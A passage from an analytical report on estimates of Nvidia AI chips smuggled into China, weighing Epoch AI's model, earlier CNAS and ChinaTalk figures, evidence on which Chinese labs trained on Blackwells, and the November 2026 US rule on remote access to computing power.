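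The number also can't be a count of smuggled chips if the rest of Epoch AI's estimates are about right. The average smuggled chip in its model is as powerful as 1.4 H100s, so 2 million of them would have the computing power of 2.8 million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI thought China had in total.

By late 2026, however, the smuggled computing power in China may have been close to 2 million H100e. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China account for more than 1.5 gigawatts. Grunewald's figures for the Super Micro servers imply about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million chips. Using Epoch AI's averages, those chips would be equivalent to 1.7 million to 2.1 million H100s. But Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026, so their total probably includes most of another year of smuggling.

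### Estimating smuggling from the chips that went missing

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and its model uses each to estimate the total. Even chips that a Chinese company smuggles for itself count in both estimates, because its front company still has to hand them over. The two estimates should therefore roughly agree.

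Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI compiled from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The list excludes attempts known to have failed. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 H100e, or 89% of the total. The largest of the other ten cases involves about 10,000 H100e and concerns Aperia, a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

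Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. Its median estimate for the accuracy of the reporting is 80%, with a 90% interval of 61–94%. It applies a separate range to individual cases because the chips may not have reached China.

Finally, the model scales the result up to include undiscovered smuggling. It uses a detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to light. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is about 25%, which implies that about three chips went unnoticed for every one that journalists or prosecutors know about.

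No one can measure the detection rate directly. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the detection rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments.

Using the middle value for each step gives a rough total:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

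The model's own median for the diversion side is much lower, at about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The main reason is that the rough sum counts the two largest cases in full before applying the 80%. The model instead treats the full amounts as upper limits, with lower limits of half for Super Micro and zero for Megaspeed. With the midpoint of each range, Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed about 56,000. The other ten cases add roughly 30,000:

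(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 614,000 H100e

That accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference. The rest probably comes from how the values are distributed within the ranges. For example, if the simulation drew low values for Megaspeed more often than high ones, the median would fall further.

Low values for Megaspeed look more reasonable now than they did in April. Nvidia has since said it visited more of the company's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, as Grunewald reports, though it hasn't said how many it found there. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

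### How much depends on the detection rate

The table shows how the diversion estimate changes with the detection rate. One column uses the whole list of allegations after the 20% discount, and the other uses the lower amount needed to reproduce the model's median of 530,000.

| Detection rate | Whole list, less 20% | Scaled to the model's median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million H100e | 1.3 million H100e |
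| 25% | 900,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 170,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between the two rates. Reaching 2 million H100 equivalents would require almost every allegation to be true and the detection rate to be about 11%. Reaching 2 million physical chips would require a rate of about 6%, which is below the range Epoch AI considers plausible.

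Epoch AI gives that range inconsistently. The main text of its report has a 90% interval of 10–80%, while a footnote has 10–60%. The footnote is probably right about what the model used. It gives a median of 24.5%, which is exactly the geometric mean of 10% and 60%:

√(10% × 60%) ≈ 24.5%

One would expect this from a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, which Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model. With an upper limit of 80%, the same calculation gives 28%. The discrepancy matters only for the low end of the estimate, since both versions have the same 10% minimum.

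A more basic objection is that a single detection rate may not fit every case. Investigators are presumably more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than a suitcase with six chips in it. Two very large cases dominate the list, so a detection rate of 25% implies that several schemes of similar size went undetected. If most of the undetected smuggling was small, the model could be wrong to multiply the large cases by the same factor as the small ones.

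A later allegation suggests the list omitted at least one huge operation. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, told The Information that she had helped arrange the shipment to China of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald says it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases.

This claim shouldn't simply be added to Epoch AI's total, because the model already allows for undiscovered smuggling. But if it is accurate, concerns chips that arrived by the end of 2025 and doesn't overlap with the other cases, the known allegations would total nearly 400,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all smuggling, known and unknown. That would mean either that investigators had by then discovered most of the trade or that the true total is higher than the median. It is too early to revise the estimate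 based on this claim, because it relies on only two people's accounts.

### Estimating smuggling from sales inside China

The other half of the model uses evidence from the buyers' end. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise fairly openly and reporters have been able to count them. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The following month, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One of those sellers said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

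Epoch AI estimates the size of this market as follows:

smuggled chips ≈ number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers (a 90% interval), each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year (a 95% interval). The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips. Epoch AI's median is that 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, with end users arranging the rest themselves:

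75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The full model's estimate for 2024 is somewhat higher, at about 169,000 chips once Epoch AI combines both sides. This is partly because a few very large dealers raise the average well above what a typical dealer sells. The simulation varies each dealer's volume and includes good and bad years for the whole market.

Epoch AI widened the range for 2025 to between 20 and 200 because reporters published fewer counts of sellers that year. It also allowed for much larger dealers from April to July, when the US was blocking sales of the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China in those months, and that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them.

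The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This is the only one of Epoch AI's published ranges that includes 2 million. The upper tail is long because the model multiplies the number of sellers by their volumes. Both are very uncertain, and a simulation that draws high values for both produces a very large total.

The closeness of the two estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, does little to confirm them, because each interval spans about a factor of ten and they were very likely to overlap. The estimates also share some evidence. Five cases were used for both, and the Financial Times may have counted some of the servers that prosecutors later described in the Super Micro case.

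### Why the blended estimate is 660,000

Epoch AI combines the two sides by drawing a total from each and taking a weighted average, again repeating this many times. It gives more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, although the heavier weight on diversion would suggest a figure closer to 530,000 than to 700,000.

The cause is the long tail of high values on both sides, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side has three equally likely results: 300,000, 600,000 and 1.5 million. The median of each is 600,000. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results:

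300,000; 450,000; 450,000; 600,000; **900,000**; 900,000; 1,050,000; 1,050,000; 1,500,000

The median is now 900,000, although nothing about smuggling has changed, because one high draw is enough to pull up the average of a pair. Extreme averages are rarer because they need both draws to be extreme, so the combined interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than either original interval, at least in proportion.

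Averaging the two sides makes sense if their errors are independent and partly cancel out, but the combined interval is too narrow if both sides share a mistake. A geometric average of the two medians would be about 610,000, so the choice of method adds perhaps 50,000 H100e. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about detection, but it is a reason not to treat 660,000 as precise.

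### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates came out lower. Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from that result to estimate the number for 2025. This table is based on Epoch AI's comparison of both estimates with its own. The ranges are 90% intervals, and the combined chip count in the middle column is Epoch AI's attempt to add the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures.

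| Period and unit | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's chip count for 2024 and 2025 is about 23% higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but its estimate of the chips' total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), is 47% higher. The larger number of chips explains about half of that gap, and a more powerful mix of chips explains the rest. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips were Hoppers, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, which has more of the older and weaker A100. For 2025, Epoch AI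 assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk does.

The three similar totals are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS, including its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and the number of chips each handles. If CNAS misjudged the size of the Chinese market, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips is the best check on this because it relies on different evidence.

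The units in the table are also easy to mix up. Tavenner cites a figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e mislabeled as chips.

### How many of the smuggled chips were Blackwells

Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, and Hoppers the other half. Half of 280,000 is 140,000 Blackwells. Counting each as 2.5 H100s gives almost the same total as Epoch AI's own 480,000 H100e for that year:

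140,000 × 2.5 + 140,000 × 1 = 490,000 H100e

Smugglers moved few if any Blackwells in 2024, so Blackwells would make up about 30% of the two-year total of 466,000 chips but slightly more than half of its computing power.

The assumption has some support from both sides of the model. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants were diverting B200s by spring 2025, and the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available chip on China's gray market during the H20 ban. Epoch AI estimates that B200s made up 55% of the roughly 24,000 chips in that report. The missing Megaspeed chips, also mostly Blackwells, are weaker evidence because they may never have gone to China.

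By DePue's best estimates, all five training runs would take up no more than about 7% of those 140,000 Blackwells. Even if the number of chips smuggled in 2025 was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, half of them would be 55,000 Blackwells, six times as many as the runs needed.

However, the evidence Epoch AI cites for smuggled Blackwells mostly concerns the B200, and smuggled B200s would not explain the four models with the fingerprint of the GB200 or GB300. The estimate doesn't show how many GB200s or GB300s smugglers brought into China.

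### The share of China's computing power

If the estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of the AI computing power located in China at the end of 2025. At the low end of the 90% interval, 290,000 H100 equivalents, the share would be about a fifth. At the high end, it would be more than half, exceeding legal imports and Chinese production combined.

CNAS estimated much smaller shares, but only for 2024. Its median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, with a range of 1–40%. For inference (running finished models), the median was 6%, with a range of 1–30%. The inference share is probably lower because Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China in 2024, and that chip is better at inference than at training.

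These shares exclude offshore compute. Epoch AI counts only chips that smugglers physically moved into China, so a Blackwell that a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia is in neither the 660,000 nor the total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and puts the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Of that total, Epoch AI's 660,000 would be about 24%, and ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 would be about 16%.

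Subtracting Epoch AI's total for chips in China from ChinaTalk's total for all chips gives a crude idea of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad:

2.8 million − 2 million = 800,000 H100e

The two organizations used different methods and both totals are very uncertain, so the true amount could be much smaller or larger. But the result suggests that renting gave Chinese companies at least as much computing power as smuggling did. Renting and smuggling together would make up about 52% of ChinaTalk's total, close to Grunewald's estimate of almost half.

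## Which route does the evidence support for each of the four labs?

The evidence on DeepSeek points to chips smuggled into China. The US government accuses Moonshot of both buying and renting Blackwells, and the best lead for its Kimi K3 model is a data center in Thailand. The public evidence on MiniMax and Ant Group is too limited to favor either route. Even for DeepSeek and Moonshot, most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources and from officials who have not published their proof.

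### DeepSeek

The most detailed account is The Information's late 2025 article *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Six people with knowledge of the matter said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells that smugglers had brought into China. The servers first went to data centers in countries that could legally buy them, and the smugglers then took them apart and imported the pieces. This method could defeat a delivery check, because an inspector who arrived before the servers were taken apart would find the chips in the declared building.

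DePue's findings fit this account. His best estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash add up to 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs, and DeepSeek released previews of both a few months after the article. The six sources had named the right generation of chip long before DePue could confirm it. But the fingerprint supports their claims about the hardware more than their claims about the smuggling, because people who know which chips a company uses don't necessarily know how it got them.

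A US official later told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Reuters had published its report by 24 February 2026, when TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) summarized it. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the US Commerce Department responded. If the official was right, the chips needed a US license to be there, whether DeepSeek owned or rented them.

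These two accounts may not be independent, because the official could have read the earlier article or relied on some of the same people. Only The Information's sources describe the smuggling itself.

Interconnect's *Why is DeepSeek hiring in Ulanqab* describes DeepSeek's job ads for data center staff in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The ads support the claim that the company has a site in the region, but the city is popular for data centers and has also attracted Huawei, Alibaba and Apple. DeepSeek's site could just as well hold Chinese chips as Blackwells.

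DeepSeek does use Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that DeepSeek optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend accelerators and that, according to Reuters, Ascends did some of the training. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek investor confirmed that the transcript was genuine and that the meeting took place in May.

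Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training run. That doesn't show that Huawei chips did the main run. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, months after DeepSeek released V4. Huawei's part in V4 is therefore compatible with a Blackwell fingerprint, because the fingerprint comes from the start of the main run.

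Liang's own total is also consistent with DeepSeek using Blackwells, but doesn't confirm it. He put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, presumably meaning Hoppers, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 Hoppers, the 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells that DePue estimates would make up 7,500 to 10,000 of the total. The rest could be older Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or both.

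The case that DeepSeek used smuggled chips in China is moderately strong. The reports agree on which chips DeepSeek used and that they were in China, and later technical evidence supports the claim about which chips. Nobody has published a shipping record, serial number or photograph that would settle where the chips were.

### Moonshot AI

On 22 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of breaking US export controls. In a post on X, he wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and had probably used them for training. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House: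 Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

The post makes two accusations with different legal consequences. Renting GB300s in Thailand was generally lawful at the time, but selling the servers to a company based in Beijing would have required a license wherever they were shipped. The alleged violation must therefore rest mainly on the servers that Moonshot "acquired".

Reports differ on where those servers were. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, writes that Moonshot was accused of obtaining restricted chips abroad. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot also got around Chinese import controls, which would make sense only if some of the hardware entered China. Moonshot could also have bought servers through a foreign subsidiary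 and left them abroad. That would have broken the 2023 rule without smuggling into China, and US officials were already examining whether other Chinese companies had done this.

Kratsios published no technical evidence, but others have since supported part of what he wrote. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, which summarizes a report by The Information, cites three people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells. DePue then found the pattern of the GB200 or GB300 in K3. Kratsios had named the GB300 almost four months earlier. If he had been guessing, he could easily have named the B200, the Blackwell most widely available on China's gray market, so he probably did have good information about the hardware.

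The evidence for Thailand is weaker because neither the three sources nor the fingerprint confirms it. OODA Loop also overstates the claim by reporting that Kratsios said Moonshot trained K3 there. In his post, Kratsios said only that training was the likely purpose.

#### What Kimi K2.7-Code adds

Kimi K2.7-Code, the hybrid model, helps date Moonshot's change of hardware. Moonshot posted it around the start of June, six weeks before K3 came out in mid-July. Its small Blackwell part matches the B200 or B300, so Moonshot had access to at least one of those chips by then. If K3's training took two to three months, as DePue assumes, Moonshot must also have had GB200s or GB300s by mid-May at the latest, and was using two kinds of Blackwell hardware at about the same time, possibly at different sites.

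The two fingerprints imply very different scales. K3 needed thousands of chips, but a single GPU can generate the starting weights for a small addition to an existing model, so an engineer could have made the part of K2.7-Code with the Blackwell fingerprint on one server rented for a day.

K2.7-Code also shows that a lab's models can still carry a Hopper fingerprint after it moves to newer chips. Most of the model's weights are Hopper-era because Moonshot reused them from an older model. A lab that keeps building on old weights could train on Blackwells for months before releasing a model with a Blackwell fingerprint, so DePue's dates are the latest possible dates for the move to Blackwells.

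#### The disputed lease in Qingyang

Two days before DePue published, Bloomberg reported on financing documents that describe Moonshot renting Blackwells inside China. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the contract was signed in August 2026 and covers 32 Super Micro servers with B300s in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. Their owner is Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that presents itself online as a seller of DJI drones. Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show how that company got them.

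The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Each server has eight GPUs, so the rent was about $253,000 per GPU, more than three times DePue's price for buying one. Bloomberg estimated the rent at roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. A lab that could get enough chips abroad would have little reason to pay this much unless it needed the chips in China, for instance to serve customers there.

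Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Lingmeixin had used the contract as security for a $30 million loan, so it had a reason to exaggerate its connection to a famous tenant. But Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, which is hard to explain if the entry was a harmless mistake. Nvidia and Super Micro both said they do no business with the companies involved.

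Moonshot could not have trained K3 on these servers, because the contract began after K3's release, the B300 has the wrong number of cores, and 256 GPUs is well below the minimum of 1,000 that DePue estimates for the run. But if the documents are accurate, Moonshot was renting chips that someone else had brought into China, probably by smuggling.

#### Moonshot's other rentals

Moonshot prefers to rent at least some of its computing power. It has advertised for someone to buy cloud computing, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*. It also has access to 20,000 Hoppers through Alibaba, one of its investors, according to the technology news site The Next Web. The location of those chips is unclear, since Chinese cloud companies sometimes lease foreign-owned chips abroad and re-lease them to customers in China.

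Those Hoppers would match about 8,000 Blackwells in computing power, more than DePue's best estimate for K3. If Moonshot already had them in the spring, it could have used them for experiments and kept the Blackwells for the main run. That would fit the claim by The Information's sources that the chips behind K3 only included Blackwells.

By November, Moonshot was seeking remote access to more Nvidia chips, in Europe, as Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It was mainly interested in running models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia after the US announced its new rule on remote access, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI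 Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

A rough calculation shows how large the Indonesian deal may have been. If $2 million per server in Qingyang was 350% above the US rate, the US rate was about $450,000. At that price, and for a contract of the same length:

$150 million ÷ $450,000 ≈ 333 servers  
333 × 8 ≈ 2,700 GPUs

That is within DePue's best estimate for K3, although the actual contract may have had a different length or price. All these negotiations came too late to explain K3, but they show that Moonshot was prepared to rent a cluster of about that size abroad, which makes the claim about Thailand more plausible.

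### MiniMax and Ant Group

Before DePue's findings, US officials and press reports had alleged Blackwell use by DeepSeek and Moonshot, as Unemployment Labs notes. MiniMax and Ant Group have attracted much less scrutiny, so the shortage of evidence about them is a poor guide to what either company did.

The one small lead on MiniMax is that it advertised for engineers to help build its own data centers, according to Epoch AI. These would give MiniMax somewhere to put chips it owns, but the advertisement doesn't specify the type of chip, and the company could still rent chips elsewhere. It could also fill the data centers with Hoppers, which it was using for the M2.7 model it released in April 2026.

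MiniMax-M3 is the easiest of the six models to explain by any route. DePue's best estimate is 500 to 600 B200s or B300s, which would fit in 63 to 75 eight-GPU servers. That is a small order for a cloud company, and prosecutors say smugglers in the Super Micro case moved far more in three weeks. The known evidence doesn't make either a cloud company or smugglers the more likely source.

The closest thing to a lead on Ant Group is still its shareholder Alibaba's lease with Megaspeed, but nobody has connected that lease to Ant's models. Ant released Ling-3.1-flash in October 2026, so if training took two to three months, it must have started by about August, the same month Ant released a model trained on Hopper chips. These dates show fairly closely when Ant switched from Hopper to Blackwell, but not where the Blackwell chips were.

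### Does the type of chip reveal the route?

Four of the six models match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia usually sells in racks of 72 linked GPUs. The estimated 2,000 to 3,000 chips for K3 would fill 28 to 42 of these racks, and those for Ling-3.1-flash would fill 16 to 23. The racks are heavy and need liquid cooling, whereas B200s and B300s also come in eight-GPU servers small enough to smuggle in a box. One might therefore expect the four models that match GB chips to come from offshore data centers.

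The known cases give this idea some support. The newest is a plan for Tencent to use 6,000 GB300s (about 83 racks) in Indonesia. It is part of roughly $3 billion in leasing deals between the British company Nscale and Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes the Financial Times. The table leaves out the chips that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand because they are part of what the test is meant to explain.

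| Case | Location of the chips | Blackwell type |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | GB200 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia (planned) | B200 or GB200, depending on the report |
| Tencent and Nscale | Indonesia (planned) | GB300 |
| Super Micro case | China (alleged) | B200 |
| Lingmeixin's servers | Qingyang, China | B300 |
| Loan filings | Shanghai, China | GB300 rack and a GB200 server |

Bayes' rule shows how much such a pattern should count:

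new odds of renting abroad = old odds × (share of GB chips among offshore rentals ÷ share of GB chips among smuggled Blackwells)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GB chips make up 60% of the Blackwells that Chinese companies rent abroad and 20% of those that smugglers bring in. GB chips would then be three times as common among rented Blackwells as among smuggled ones, so someone who began with even odds would put the chance of an offshore rental at 75% after finding that a lab used a GB chip. If the smuggled share were 40%, the ratio would be 1.5 and the chance would be 60%. Nobody has measured either share, and six cases are far too few to estimate them.

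There are also reasons to doubt the inference. The Shanghai rack shows that at least one complete system probably reached China. A rack is made of separate trays, so it would suit the method that The Information's sources described for DeepSeek, which was to take equipment apart and import the pieces. Smugglers would also have had a source in Southeast Asia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware, apparently including GB300s, after Nvidia cut it off in 2025.

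Power and cooling would not have stopped a Chinese lab either. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, 3,000 GPUs would need about 6 megawatts. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei accelerators, linked in systems of 384 chips each, would use about 23 megawatts. A company that can run those systems could presumably learn to run a few dozen Nvidia racks, although it would have to do so without Nvidia's support.

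The labs also had a technical reason to want these racks. Their models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network and so require chips to exchange data constantly. ARY News' *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshoot AI* reported Nvidia's claim that its 72-chip server ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking ten times as fast as its previous generation of servers, mainly because of the number of chips and the fast links between them. A gain like that could justify paying smugglers a large markup.

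The chip type therefore makes offshore data centers only slightly more likely for K3 and Ling-3.1-flash. It raises the likelihood even less for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the other evidence points to Inner Mongolia. For the two models with the B200 or B300 pattern, it provides almost no evidence for either route, because servers of that kind are clearly available through both.

### Reactions to DePue's findings

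Early reactions focused more on the law than on DePue's method. The day after he published, unnamed experts noted that a hardware match does not prove that a lab got its chips illegally, according to SETN's *黃仁勳真完了？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. DePue had made the same point himself, and it does not affect his technical result.

It is unclear whether any of the four labs, Nvidia or the Chinese government has given a detailed answer to the findings. Moonshot's and Nvidia's statements about Qingyang came two days before the findings and concern other chips. A lab that disagreed with DePue could publish its initialization code and show that a Hopper or a Chinese chip produces the same numbers. A lab that had rented its Blackwells legally could clear itself of smuggling by naming the data center, but this would invite US pressure on the owner, so a refusal to comment would be poor evidence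 of guilt.

One partial check on the size of the clusters was already available. In the summer of 2026, Cunningham estimated that 50,000 GB300s could in theory complete a training run like K3's in about five days. Spreading the same work over two to three months gives:

50,000 × 5 days = 250,000 chip-days  
250,000 ÷ 90 days ≈ 2,800 chips  
250,000 ÷ 60 days ≈ 4,200 chips

DePue's best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 is close to the lower figure. This agreement is limited evidence, because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used and both estimates rely on an assumed amount. Cunningham also thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model. On that basis, developing K3 would have taken at least 1.25 million chip-days, or about 3,400 GB300s running for a year, though Moonshot could have done much of the earlier work on its Hoppers.

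## What did the US rule of November 2026 change?

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to any data center that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Most shipments of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too. If the five training runs whose size DePue estimated took place in rented data centers, the rule would have covered all of them, based on his best estimates. The rule does less about smuggling, which was already illegal.

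### Where the rule came from

No official appears to have linked the rule to DePue's report, which came out four days before BIS filed the rule. BIS did not mention the findings in its press release, and neither did John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, when he welcomed the rule. The timing also makes a connection unlikely. By the day DePue published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that officials were finishing the rule. Johnson's (2026) *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* reports that the text is 132 pages long, which officials could hardly have written in four days.

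Journalists connected the rule to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed instead. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the affair, and CBS News made the same link in its headline, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. But as Bureaucracy Times points out in *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the rule doesn't name Megaspeed as its cause. The scandal may have sped up a rule that officials had already drafted. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so the pressure probably came from above the agency.

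Johnson's article also mentions reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. The "$12 Billion Supply Network" in Outlook India's headline probably refers to those deals, and only some of the chips may have gone to China.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the details.

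### How much computing power is "significant"?

The rule requires chip suppliers to consider who will use a data center as well as who owns it. BIS still controls the chips, and the license requirement falls on whoever ships or transfers them. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has not entirely reversed its old position that selling computing power over a network isn't an export. The legal change is therefore narrower than the one described in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which says the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export.

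A license is required if the supplier knows that the data center will give "significant" computing power to a company that is based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The data center can be anywhere in the world. The requirement also covers indirect access, so going through a third party, as Tencent reportedly did in Japan, would not avoid it.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed that BIS uses in its export controls:

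TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value

A chip can usually work with values of several lengths, and its rating is the highest result. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit values, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The threshold is therefore equal to 200 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

The table applies the same calculation to other chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

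| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

At DePue's best estimates, Kimi K3's 2,000 to 3,000 chips would be about 7 to 15 times the threshold, depending on whether they were GB200s or GB300s, and MiniMax-M3, the smallest run, would exceed it by at least half. Two runs would stay within the threshold, but only at the bottom of DePue's ranges: MiniMax-M3 with 200 B200s or B300s, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 250 B200s.

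The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once without a license, but not for how long, so a lab could stay below it and train for longer. This would be impractical for the largest runs. By Cunningham's estimate, a run like K3's takes about 250,000 chip-days on GB300s, so 200 of them would need almost three and a half years, and no leading lab would wait that long. Smaller runs would still be practical. If DePue's best estimates are right, MiniMax-M3 needed only about 30,000 to 54,000 chip-days, which 333 B200s could supply in three to five and a half months.

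A lab could also try to divide its chips among several data centers, but BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. That should catch most attempts to split a training run, because the chips in a run have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model at separate sites would be easier, since each site can answer different users' questions independently.

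It is less clear how BIS would treat several small Chinese customers at one site. The agency's explanation of the rule refers to an entity in some places and to companies in others. If BIS counts each customer separately, ten unrelated startups could each rent 190 GB300s in the same building. If it adds them together, those rentals would total nearly ten times the limit.

### What suppliers have to check

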